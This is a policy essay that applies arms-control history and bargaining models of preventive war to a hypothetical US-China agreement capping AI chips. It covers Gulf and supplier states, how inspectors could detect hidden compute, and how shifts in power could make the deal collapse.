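In 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China had 14%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That leaves about a tenth for all other countries. The two countries also account for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models, according to a chart that Dror Poleg built from Epoch AI's database of notable models. No third state is close to a breakout today, but several could get closer.

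The Gulf states are building large data centres quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United Arab Emirates needs about 22 months from project approval to running chips, the shortest time of the ten countries they studied, although the estimate excludes the effects of the Iran war. The UAE is planning 5 gigawatts of AI data centres with American companies, and the first 200 megawatts are due this year, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At about one kilowatt per H100, 200 megawatts would run roughly 200,000 chips, as many as State C starts with. The full 5 gigawatts would run 5 million, more than State A has.

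Electricity may limit these plans. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). Saudi Arabia is adding capacity in smaller steps. Its state-owned company Humain announced another 84 megawatts in October, 50 of them for an American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

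The war could also make the chips harder to count. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reports that the UAE now plans to spread its campus over many sites and is considering putting some of them underground or inside mountains. These measures are meant to protect the data centres from missiles, but they would also hide them from satellites.

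Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so American companies may well own or rent many of the chips in the Gulf. State B might therefore worry more about A using C's chips than about C itself. If A could use all of C's 1.6 million chips in year three, A's breakout time would fall from 247 days to 185, and its margin from 127 days to 65. To prevent this, drafters could make chips that a party's companies own or rent abroad count towards that party's cap.

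Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands matter because they make the chips or the tools for making them. The supply chain depends on TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, chipmaking equipment companies in Japan, and South Korea, which is home to two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory. South Korea also has advanced logic factories, so it may be the best placed of the four to build up its own stock. It had no major publicly known cluster in operation as of June, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but companies have announced 4 gigawatts of projects there. None of the four makes everything an AI chip needs, so any of them would find it hard to break out if the others refused to help. They mainly affect how fast everyone else's stock can grow.

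A third group of states has money, people or sites. Europe 2031 counts about 5 gigawatts of large announced projects in India, 3.6 in Canada and 2.5 in Brazil, many of which may never get built. France has announced €109 billion of AI investment and is pursuing a data-centre venture with the UAE worth more than $30 billion. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It also finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. If an agreement restricted research in the two leading countries, some of their researchers might move to countries without those restrictions.

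A third state could also steal a trained model, or download one from a developer that publishes its weights, and would then need far fewer chips. The American export rule of November 2026 removed the general control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster, although BIS can still restrict particular models.

### The enforcement breaking point

As algorithms improve, states with far fewer chips than C become a concern. Koopmanschap and Barten study how well an agreement's controls would hold up as the computation needed for a violation falls. They call the level at which a control stops working its *enforcement breaking point*.

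An agreement has to stop misuse of monitored chips, track new chips, and find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the monitoring of known chips to keep working, because inspectors check each chip individually and can cut the power to a whole building if necessary. New chips also remain traceable while only a few factories can make them. The search for hidden chips fails first, because inspectors have to find an undeclared building, and the smaller it is, the more it looks like any other building.

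A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The 10,000-chip limit rests mainly on that one study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

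In the running example, a developer willing to train for two years would need the following number of chips if the required computation fell threefold each year.

| Years after signing | Chips needed (H100-equivalents) | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 million | Very high; about the size of the world's largest data centre in 2026 |
| 2 | 132,000 | High, even if the owner tries to hide it |
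| 3 | 44,000 | Inspectors could not rule out a concealed site |
| 5 | 4,900 | Satellites might miss it even if nobody hid it |

At signing, only State A has enough chips. Two years later, C's original 200,000 chips would be enough, as would the stock of any other state or company with that many. By year five, the parties would have to watch very many possible violators while their best way of finding them was failing.

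Hidden clusters are hardest to find in states outside the agreement. Satellites can observe these states without permission, but aircraft need access to their airspace, and checking electricity records usually requires help from local utilities. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the owners of about a million chips worldwide may be untraceable, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

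### China and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them. China was not a party and kept building such missiles. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that China had more than 2,000 missiles and that about 95% of them would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

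Russia had similar complaints about its neighbours. In October 2007, Russia and the United States jointly invited other countries to give up the same missiles. The two governments offered nothing in return, and no country with a large missile force accepted.

When President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, he blamed Russia for violating it and objected that China was free to build the missiles it banned. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made the same point about China to NATO allies that December. On 2 August 2019, the day the withdrawal took effect, Pompeo called Russia "solely responsible" for the treaty's demise, but he also said the United States wanted arms control that included China. A day later, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he would like to deploy intermediate-range missiles in Asia, preferably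 within months.

Russian cheating explains more of the withdrawal than China's missiles do. From 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and later of deploying it. Russia denied the violation, but NATO agreed with the American finding. Washington had stayed in the treaty for years while China's arsenal grew, and it gave notice only after Russia ignored a 60-day deadline to comply. But it had also tolerated the Russian violation for more than four years. Most likely, the violation gave the United States grounds for leaving, and China's missiles made the treaty seem less worth saving.

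The INF Treaty also left the United States another way to respond to China, because it allowed missiles launched from ships and aircraft. An AI agreement that capped all of a party's chips would leave no such alternative, so pressure from an outsider could grow faster.

### What the parties could do about outsiders

The parties could invite C to join and offer it benefits for doing so. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests giving members access to shared computing for beneficial uses, and giving poorer countries financial and technical help. The UAE made a similar bargain on a smaller scale when it agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips and other technology.

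The terms of accession can give C a reason to delay joining. If C joins after one year and freezes its stock, its breakout time is 2,200 days. If it waits until year three, it keeps 1.6 million chips, more than B has, and its breakout time is 573 days. The agreement could remove this incentive by basing every later member's cap on its stock at the original signing date.

Cutting off C's chip supply would gain more time than any other measure. If C could get no more chips after year two, its stock would stay at 800,000 and its breakout time at 1,115 days until algorithms improved. The United States already claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, and the November rule kept that authority in place worldwide. China would also have to refuse to sell to C, since a cap on China's own stock would give its chipmakers a strong reason to export.

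The supplier states would also have to cooperate. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies took part, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make the most advanced AI chips. That makes Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands the most valuable early members. Taiwan would probably need a special arrangement, because China does not recognise it as a state.

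The team also expects outsiders' chips to wear out, and they will, but at a failure rate of 1% a year, C would still have about 720,000 of its 800,000 chips after ten years. C could also keep working on better algorithms, which a chip embargo would not prevent.

The agreement could include a trigger that requires the parties to act before C becomes dangerous. If the trigger applied once any outsider had 1 million H100-equivalents, C would reach it after 2.3 years, two years before it matched A and more than three years before A and B lost their protection. The response should be supply restrictions or an offer of membership rather than automatically higher caps, which would bring back the danger between A and B.

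Measuring C's stock would be difficult. If estimates were as uncertain as most of Epoch AI's, the parties could disagree by a year about when the trigger applied. A party that wanted higher limits might also exaggerate C's strength, so the parties would need to agree in advance on who makes the estimate.

A right to withdraw makes an agreement easier to sign, but withdrawing would not slow C and would end the limits between A and B. Under MIRI's draft, a state that leaves must first spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters and other dangerous assets. This protects the remaining members, but it also prevents a party from leaving to catch up with an outsider.

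### The objection that a deal would lock in a hierarchy

To the excluded states, a freeze at 4 million chips for A, 1 million for B and 200,000 for C could look like two great powers protecting their lead. Critics have long made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and asks everyone else to give them up. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield expects the same complaint about his proposed Secure Chips Agreement and names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as states that might resent limits on their access to chips.

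Belfield replies that American export controls already restrict chips worldwide, whereas his agreement would let any state that met the safety rules buy them. A state that failed to qualify could try again later. MIRI argues instead that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so the excluded states would also benefit from the halt. This argument will persuade only governments that share MIRI's view of the danger.

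How well Belfield's reply works depends on what a state can get without a deal. In July 2026, the United States let the UAE's government and approved companies buy advanced AI chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE would therefore lose by joining an agreement that capped its stock of chips, unless the parties offered it something else or the United States withdrew the exemption. Countries that need licences under the November rule, such as Malaysia and Brazil, could gain from an agreement that promised them a reliable supply of chips.

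Shared computing could make the hierarchy easier to accept but wouldn't remove it. If the shared chips stayed in American and Chinese data centres, those two governments could cut off access in a dispute. A smaller state might reasonably ask to host some of the chips on its own soil under international inspection, or for a vote on how the parties raise the caps.

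## When a shift in power makes a deal impossible

A party that expects to lose its protection in four years may refuse a deal that would benefit both sides today. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly to explain why states go to war. They treat war as a failure of bargaining between two states that want the same thing, such as a province or influence over a neighbour, and can either agree on how to divide it or fight over it.

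### Why war is a puzzle

Fighting destroys things, so the two sides together have less after a war than before it. Whatever the result, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand and save the costs. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that many standard explanations of war don't account for this. To explain a war, one must show why a state couldn't get a better deal without fighting, as well as why it expected to gain from the war.

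In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31.

The general version sets the value of the prize at 1. State A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would reduce A's payoff by cA and State B's by cB. War is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B, so both prefer peace if A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB, an interval called the bargaining range. If A has an 80% chance of winning and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. A strong state can demand a large share, but its strength alone does not give it a reason to fight.

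The costs of war are measured relative to the value of the issue in dispute, so a state that cares intensely about the issue has low costs in this sense, even if the war would be terrible.

### Private information and commitment problems

States can fail to reach a deal within the bargaining range because each knows things about its own army and resolve that the other doesn't. If both people in Fearon's example feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate. A state that reveals its war plan to prove its strength may spoil the plan. Fearon concludes that a state can sometimes show its resolve only by doing something that risks war.

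A commitment problem, by contrast, can arise even when both sides know everything, including who would win a war and which deals would be better than fighting, so better information does not remove it. Fearon points out that a preventive war can happen partly because the two sides agree about how their power is shifting.

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that private information explains long wars poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time each side usually had a good idea of what the other could do. Private information is also a strange explanation for Britain's decision to fight in 1939, because the British government became less willing to satisfy Hitler as it grew surer of what he wanted.

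Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. Fearon accepted this as a third possible cause of war but doubted that it mattered much in practice. Powell thinks it is another commitment problem. Two states could draw lots for the throne with the same odds that a war would give them, and both would be better off than if they fought. But the loser might refuse to accept the result.

### A two-period test

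The political scientist Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes give a simple condition for when a shift in power makes a deal impossible. Two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A is the declining party, and its probability of winning a war falls from pH (high) in the first period to pL (low) in the second. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on. A war reduces A's total payoff by cA and B's by cB, whichever period it starts in. Both states value the two periods equally.

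In the second period, B could get 1 − pL − cB by fighting, so it won't accept less. That leaves at most pL + cB for A.

In the first period, the most B can offer A is the whole prize, which is worth 1. If A keeps the peace, it can therefore get at most 1 + pL + cB over the two periods. If A fights at once, it has a pH chance of winning both prizes and pays the cost of war, so fighting is worth 2pH − cA. A fights if that is more than the best peace it can get, which is when

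pH + (pH − pL) > 1 + cA + cB

On the left, pH is A's present chance of winning and pH − pL is how much that chance is about to fall. On the right, 1 is the most B can hand over in the first period, and cA + cB is what the two sides together save by not fighting.

Suppose pH is 0.8, pL is 0.3 and each party's cost of fighting is 0.1. The left side of the inequality is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 and the right side is 1.2, so bargaining fails. A can get 1.5 by fighting now but at most 1.4 by keeping the peace.

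There is still a deal that both would prefer to war. B could give A the whole prize now and 0.55 of it in the second period. A would get 1.55 in total instead of 1.5, and B would get 0.45 instead of the 0.3 it could expect from a war now. But in the second period, B can get 0.6 by fighting, so it will no longer settle for 0.45. A needs at least 0.5 in that period to make waiting worthwhile, but B will leave it at most 0.4.

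A deal becomes impossible only if the declining party is also strong at the start. With these costs, a state whose current chance of winning is 60% or less would never fight, even if its chance were about to drop to zero, because B could compensate it fully in the first period.

### Why the declining party fears the peace

In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept." In the example, A attacks even though nobody would fight in the second period. B would ask for more, and A would agree because its chances in a war had become so poor. A could count on at least 0.7 of the second prize if it kept its present strength, but it gets 0.4 at best after the shift.

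Fearon uses the 1991 Gulf War as an illustration. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled so much oil that it could set terms for everyone who needed it. That was the danger, even though Iraq would not have invaded the United States.

The same fear influenced German leaders in 1914, who saw Russia's military power growing quickly. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, without attacking either country. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the fear made them more willing to risk war. Fearon does not claim that the fear caused the war on its own.

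This can happen even if B is neither aggressive nor dishonest, because B only has to use its stronger position when it has one. A also has a commitment problem. If A could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept B's larger demands, B's growth would give B no extra bargaining power, and A would have no need to fight in the first period. But when the second period arrives, A does better by giving in than by fighting, and B knows this.

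### Splitting the shift into smaller steps

Now suppose A's chance of winning falls in two steps, from 0.8 to 0.55 and then to 0.3. The left side of the condition is 1.05 for the first step and 0.80 for the second. Both are below 1.2, so each step passes the test. This is why renegotiating an agreement at intervals, before too much has changed, is appealing in theory.

Passing the test at each step does not guarantee peace, because the test extends only one period ahead. Two steps take three periods, and a war now would decide who gets all three prizes. That war is worth 3 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 2.3 to A. If A waits, it gets at most 1 in the first period. B could then get 0.8 by fighting over the remaining two prizes, so it would leave A at most 1.2 of them. The best peace is worth 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 to A, which is less than 2.3, so A still fights.

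The smaller steps help a lot. If A's chance dropped to 0.3 all at once, after the first of the three periods, the best peace would be worth only 1.7. Peace would then hold only if war cost each side at least 0.4. With two steps, a cost of 0.15 to each side is enough.

The two-period test simplifies in other ways too. It gives the future the same weight as the present, although governments often care more about the next few years. It assumes that both states know exactly how far power will shift, and that one war settles everything for good. It also assumes that B cannot choose to grow more slowly, A cannot arm to keep up, and no third state can interfere. A drafter can use the test to spot a dangerous shift, but a pass does not prove that the shift is safe.

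### Powell's general condition

Powell extends the argument to an endless series of periods. Each state multiplies the value of the next period by a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A state with a δ of 0.9 values next year's prize at 90% of this year's. The whole stream of prizes is worth V = 1 ÷ (1 − δ).

Let MA be the amount that A could secure by force and MB the amount that B could. From the next period on, B will never accept less than it could take by fighting then. Bargaining therefore fails if

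MA(now) + δ × MB(next period) > V

A deal is impossible when what the declining party could take today and what the rising party could take tomorrow add up to more than the total value available. In the two-period example, which has no discounting, A could take 1.5 now and B could take 0.6 later, for a total of 2.1, but the two prizes together are worth only 2.

Powell writes the same condition in another way:

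δ × MB(next period) − MB(now) > V − [MA(now) + MB(now)]

The left side is the increase in B's power over one period, and the right side is the surplus from peace, meaning what would be left over if each state got only what it could take by force. Bargaining fails when the increase exceeds the surplus.

If war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake and both states are very patient, a single lasting shift rules out peace when

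shift in the chance of winning × (1 − d) > d

If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, the rising state's chance of winning has to grow by more than 25 percentage points to make a deal impossible. Impatient states can tolerate a bigger shift. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and a rising state that starts with a 20% chance of winning, the threshold is 30 points. If war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no shift is large enough to make fighting worthwhile.

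These thresholds depend heavily on how the model treats the costs of war. In Fearon's 1995 model, war has a fixed, one-time cost. To a very patient state, that cost is tiny compared with an endless stream of future prizes, so almost any lasting shift in power is enough to cause war. In Powell's version, war destroys a share of every future prize, so it takes a much larger shift to cause war. Both are reasonable ways to describe a war, and it is hard to tell from historical evidence which is more accurate, so any exact threshold is hard to defend.

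### What large, rapid shifts have in common

Powell's main claim is that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war that look unrelated. One is preemptive war, in which each side gains by striking first. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. If war would destroy 20% of the value at stake, very patient states can't reach a stable deal when a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it attacks than if it defends. The same threshold applies to a lasting shift in power.

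Fearon doubts that this often happens in its pure form. European leaders in July 1914 strongly believed that attacking first gave an advantage, but until then they had stayed at peace while holding the same weapons.

Powell finds the same pattern inside states, in coups and long civil wars. He also describes a government that expects to lose office unless it wins a war. Such a government may turn down a deal that would suit the country as a whole, because its domestic rivals can't credibly promise to look after it once they are in power.

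A state can also choose war when power isn't shifting, if guarding against its rival costs too much. Models that treat defence as free leave out this possibility. Powell quotes a 1953 letter by President Eisenhower about the Soviet Union. Eisenhower apparently thought the United States could deter a Soviet attack, but worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some kind of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best moment.

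### When a concession shifts power

Sometimes states bargain over something that is itself a source of strength. A state that gives up a fortified border region loses territory and becomes easier to attack, so its rival can soon demand more. One might therefore expect the state to refuse the first demand.

In an unpublished 1996 paper, which Powell discusses at length, Fearon found that concessions that shift power usually don't lead to war. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, the rising state makes a series of demands, each as large as its rival will accept without fighting, and the declining state gradually loses power without a war.

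The result changes if a single concession causes a sudden jump in power, as handing over a mountain pass or river crossing might. The state that holds the pass may then prefer to fight, because it would face much larger demands after giving it up. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can lead to war if the states are patient enough. Powell shows that this again depends on treating the losses from war as a fixed amount. If war destroys 20% of the value, the jump has to be at least 25 points to make war certain.

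Finland's refusal to give up a few small islands in 1939 may be an example. Stalin seems to have wanted them to defend Leningrad. The Finns held out largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

### Slow shifts can also cause war

Krainin (2015) showed that a relatively slow shift in power can also cause a preventive war if it goes on for long enough. The war may come only after a delay, so several peaceful years are weak evidence that a shift is harmless.

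Suppose a rising state's chance of winning a war starts at 20% and grows by two points a year for 25 years, and war would destroy 20% of the value. Each year's shift is far smaller than the roughly 25 points that would rule out a deal on its own. If both states have a discount factor (δ) of 0.99, the whole future is worth 100 yearly prizes, and fighting now is worth 64 of them to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state can give it everything for 25 years but will then insist on the share it could get by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth only about 56 to the declining state, so it fights.

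With a δ of 0.95, the same shift leaves room for peace, because the bad years are too far away to matter much. Patience makes peace harder here, because a patient state gives more weight to the years in which it will be weak. Patience usually makes cooperation easier, since a state that cares about the future has more to lose from a quarrel.

### Can the rising party hold itself back?

In the models so far, B can't control its own growth. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why B wouldn't give up some of its future strength to avoid being attacked. In his basic model, states can bargain over the sources of their power as well as the prize, and they never go to war, however large or fast the expected shift would otherwise have been.

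In the two-period example, B would only have to give up a fifth of its expected rise to make peace as good for A as war. If B limited its growth so that A's later chance of winning was 0.4 instead of 0.3, A could get 1.5 from peace, the same as from war. B would get 0.5 from peace, compared with 0.3 from war.

Chadefaux finds many historical cases of such restraint. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of the French navy to about two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. When Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, the partition of Poland in 1772 gave Austria territory to offset Russia's gains. Chadefaux suspects that restraint is even more common than the records show, because a state that expects a hostile reaction may never start building.

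But some sources of power are hard to trade. A state can't hand over its experience or forget what it knows. Others, such as a first nuclear weapon, can't be divided, so the rising state may have to choose between giving up too little and giving up so much that it becomes the vulnerable one.

The sources of power may also be valuable in themselves. A larger economy can support a larger army, but it also makes people richer, and Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours. Unequal patience can then cause war. A declining state that cares a lot about the future wants large concessions now to protect its later position, but a rising state that cares mostly about the present won't make them. Fearon assumed that both states were equally patient when he found that small concessions keep the peace.

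A rising state's restraint also has to be hard to reverse. Scrapping half its fleet reduces what it can do next year, but if it only promises not to build a fleet, other states still have to trust it to keep its word as it grows stronger.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), treat a rise in power as the result of a deliberate military investment. If the declining state can see the investment as it happens and can credibly threaten to attack, the rising state doesn't invest, and there is peace. If the rising state can invest in secret, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before the declining state finds out. The declining state knows this, so it may attack on suspicion alone, even when the rising state has made no such investment. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

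Inspections play a larger role in this argument than in the simpler models. Inspectors can show that a state has not started a particular weapons programme, which removes one reason to attack it. They can't stop its economy from growing, however, and a declining state may fear that growth even if it can measure it perfectly.

### Objections and empirical tests

Many large shifts in power have ended peacefully. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Britain gave way to the United States in the Western Hemisphere without fighting a preventive war. Bargaining theorists can explain this by saying that the losses from war would have been too great or that the shift was too slow. But they can rarely estimate those losses without already knowing the outcome, and the explanation is convincing only if they can.

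Erik Gartzke takes the objection further in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999). He argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out is partly random. Explaining a particular war is then like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon had already accepted part of this point, since states always have secrets and never have a world government to enforce their promises, so neither fact can explain why one dispute leads to war and another doesn't. He thought the explanation had to come from things that vary, such as the size of the shift and the cost of fighting.

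Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the usual commitment models are incomplete theories of war because they explain why fighting starts but not how it removes the problem that started it. The models therefore can't explain why the two sides eventually make peace. In most of the models here, one war eliminates the loser or gives the winner everything, which real wars seldom do.

Other critics think the models leave out politics. Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that leaders of declining authoritarian states had preferred preventive war, while no democracy had started one against a rising challenger. Democracies had instead accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces, depending partly on whether the challenger was also a democracy. Many people would call the 2003 invasion of Iraq a preventive war by a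 democracy, but Iraq was never close to overtaking the United States.

The theory is hard to test statistically because it concerns what leaders expected, while the available data mostly record the power that states actually had. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson estimated the shifts that leaders could have foreseen and found that expected shifts make war more likely. But the effect is small, and expected shifts explain less than 1% of the variation in conflict between states. A forecast of a large shift is therefore a reason to examine an agreement closely, but a poor basis for predicting that it will collapse.

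Leaders' motives are also hard to establish in individual cases. Barry Posen's *Putin's Preventive War* (2025) uses the theory to interpret Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but historians will probably argue for a long time about how much the decision to invade came from strategic calculation and how much from nationalist or imperial ideology.

A forecaster with only a range of possible shifts in power should pay particular attention to the extreme end. Less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous, according to *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), which combines a formal model with data on major powers from 1816 to 1992. The data also support the model's prediction that higher interest rates on government debt make war more likely.

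## Who would fear the future in a US-China AI agreement

Bargaining theory is mostly about war, but an AI agreement could collapse without one. A party that expected to weaken could leave the agreement and start buying chips again. It could break out with the chips it already has, openly or in secret. It could also attack the other side's data centres and chip factories by sabotage, cyberattack or air strike.

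Each of these actions depends on a different kind of strength. A breakout succeeds if the state finishes before its rival can respond, so it depends on the breakout margin. Leaving benefits the state if it can build up faster than its rival once the limits end, which depends on factories, electricity and algorithms. Using force depends on whether the state can find the targets and how the victim might retaliate. The theory's single "chance of winning" therefore becomes a separate estimate for each action, and what matters is the estimate for the party's best option.

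### How well the theory fits

The chance of a successful breakout can change much more suddenly than the number of chips. In the running example, State B's chip stock doubles every year. If estimates of B's margin have a standard deviation of 50 days, B's chance of finishing a breakout before A can stop it is under 1% in year two, about 35% in year three and 76% in year four. In Powell's model, jumps that large can rule out a deal.

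But being exposed doesn't give A a good way to act early. A's own margin is still 127 days, so B could stop A from breaking out. A would have to leave the agreement and build more chips, or use force. The theory predicts preventive action only if A is still strong enough to gain from one of these options.

The costs also differ from those of an ordinary war. If a race to superintelligence ended with nobody in control of the AI, both sides could lose everything. In Powell's formula, the chance of that outcome can serve as the share of the stakes that "war" destroys. If both governments put the chance at 5%, the formula rules out a deal once the expected shift in power exceeds about 5 points. At 30%, the shift would have to exceed 43 points. An agreement could therefore survive a larger shift in power if both governments fear the technology.

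The models also fit AI agreements poorly in other ways. A state that leaves an AI agreement can rejoin, so leaving is less drastic than war and probably more likely. The models assume that the two sides divide a fixed prize, but AI could make both countries much richer, so one could fall behind its rival and still be better off than today. Compensating a party with chips would also change the balance of power again.

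### The case that the United States is declining

American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, roughly 2% of the country's GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie still considers the American lead fragile, because limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are making it harder to build clusters at home while China mobilises to close the gap.

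A cap would stop that spending from extending the lead. Unless the agreement also covered China's factories, China could improve them in the meantime and be in a stronger position whenever the limits ended or the parties renegotiated them. Plan A would go further by deliberately helping others catch up. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, dozens of companies reach the frontier.

An American government that believed this forecast would want to negotiate soon, while its lead could still win concessions. It would ask for limits on Chinese chip factories and memory production, caps in proportion to present stocks, and replacement rules that didn't favor the side with its own factories. It would also want the option to leave quickly if those limits failed. China would prefer to wait. If it had to sign now, it would want a short agreement, caps that rise towards equality, and freedom to keep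 building factories.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, has a different worry, arguing that China favours AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. It reasons that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because the law would make them, and that Beijing expects to benefit from cheating while they comply. If so, hidden violations would weaken the United States' position even if China's declared chip stock never grew. Inspections could greatly reduce that problem.

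### The case that China is declining

Without an agreement, the computing gap may widen for several years. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a projection that China's AI computing capacity will rise from 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025 to 2,782 in 2028. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so these figures correspond to roughly 1 million and 2.8 million H100s. China's capacity would grow about 40% a year, while the world's rated capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in one year. If both rates continued, China's share of world capacity would fall by almost half every year.

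They probably won't both continue. The projection is over a year old, and in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei alone makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. China could decline until about 2028 and then rise. If Beijing expected this, it would be keen to sign soon but unwilling to accept fixed limits that lasted into the 2030s.

AI research could widen the gap faster than chips do. A country with better AI and more chips can use more and better AI systems to improve the next generation, so a small lead may compound into a large one. China's position would then worsen over time, even if its chip factories grew on schedule. But the AI Futures Project, which takes such acceleration seriously, doesn't expect the winner of a race to be far ahead.

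A Chinese government that expected to fall behind would want an agreement now. It would ask for the same cap on both countries' AI capabilities, limits on using AI to do AI research, access to foreign chips, and a long notice period before the United States could withdraw. Washington would have good reason to wait. Chatham House argues that the United States, as home to many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to limit them by treaty when it could regulate them at home.

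Beijing doesn't always behave as if it were running out of time. It turned away most of the H200 chips it could have bought in 2026, and Chatham House thinks Beijing cannot accept verification. The blogger Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, suggests that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control. If so, more warnings about superintelligence wouldn't change their preference.

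### Declining inside the agreement or outside it

Both cases can be right because they are about different futures. China might fall behind if the race continues, while the United States might lose its lead if an agreement freezes chips but leaves Chinese factories running. China would then have reasons to sign and to stay. The United States would have a reason to refuse, and if it signed anyway, it would be more likely than China to leave.

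Friedman sees a version of this problem in Plan A. The plan offers China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. He concludes that verification cannot produce a deal if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

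That conclusion is correct but incomplete, because what a government will accept depends on what it expects without a deal. If American officials came to think that racing had a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, they might accept a division they would reject today.

### When both expect to decline, or both to rise

The two governments don't need to share a forecast. Suppose Washington expects to secure 40% of the stakes if it waits five years without an agreement, and Beijing expects to secure 25%. These shares total only 65%, so many divisions would give each government more than it expects from waiting, and both should want an agreement soon. Each would also willingly limit its own growth, since neither expects to grow faster than the other.

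But the US and China can't both lose ground to each other. Within a few years, one of them would discover that it was gaining ground and start to resent the limits. If the negotiations failed while both governments were still pessimistic, the situation would be dangerous, because each would think its best chance to act was now.

But both sides can be right to expect a loss of protection, because algorithmic progress can expose each to a breakout by the other even under a perfect freeze. Extra chips for either side would make this worse. The parties would have to lower their caps together or detect and stop a breakout faster.

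Now suppose both are optimistic, and Washington expects 75% from waiting and Beijing 60%. No division can satisfy both unless they think racing would destroy at least 26% of the stakes. They might still sign a short agreement, because each would expect to renegotiate from a stronger position, and neither would have much reason to leave early. The danger would come when one of them realised it had been wrong and suddenly became the declining party, perhaps with little time left to act.

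### Would a state use force?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the belief that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. People who urge the United States to race usually hold this belief. The paper argues that if the belief is true and China knows it, China must see an American project as a threat to its survival. China would have a reason not to interfere only if it didn't understand the danger, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself.

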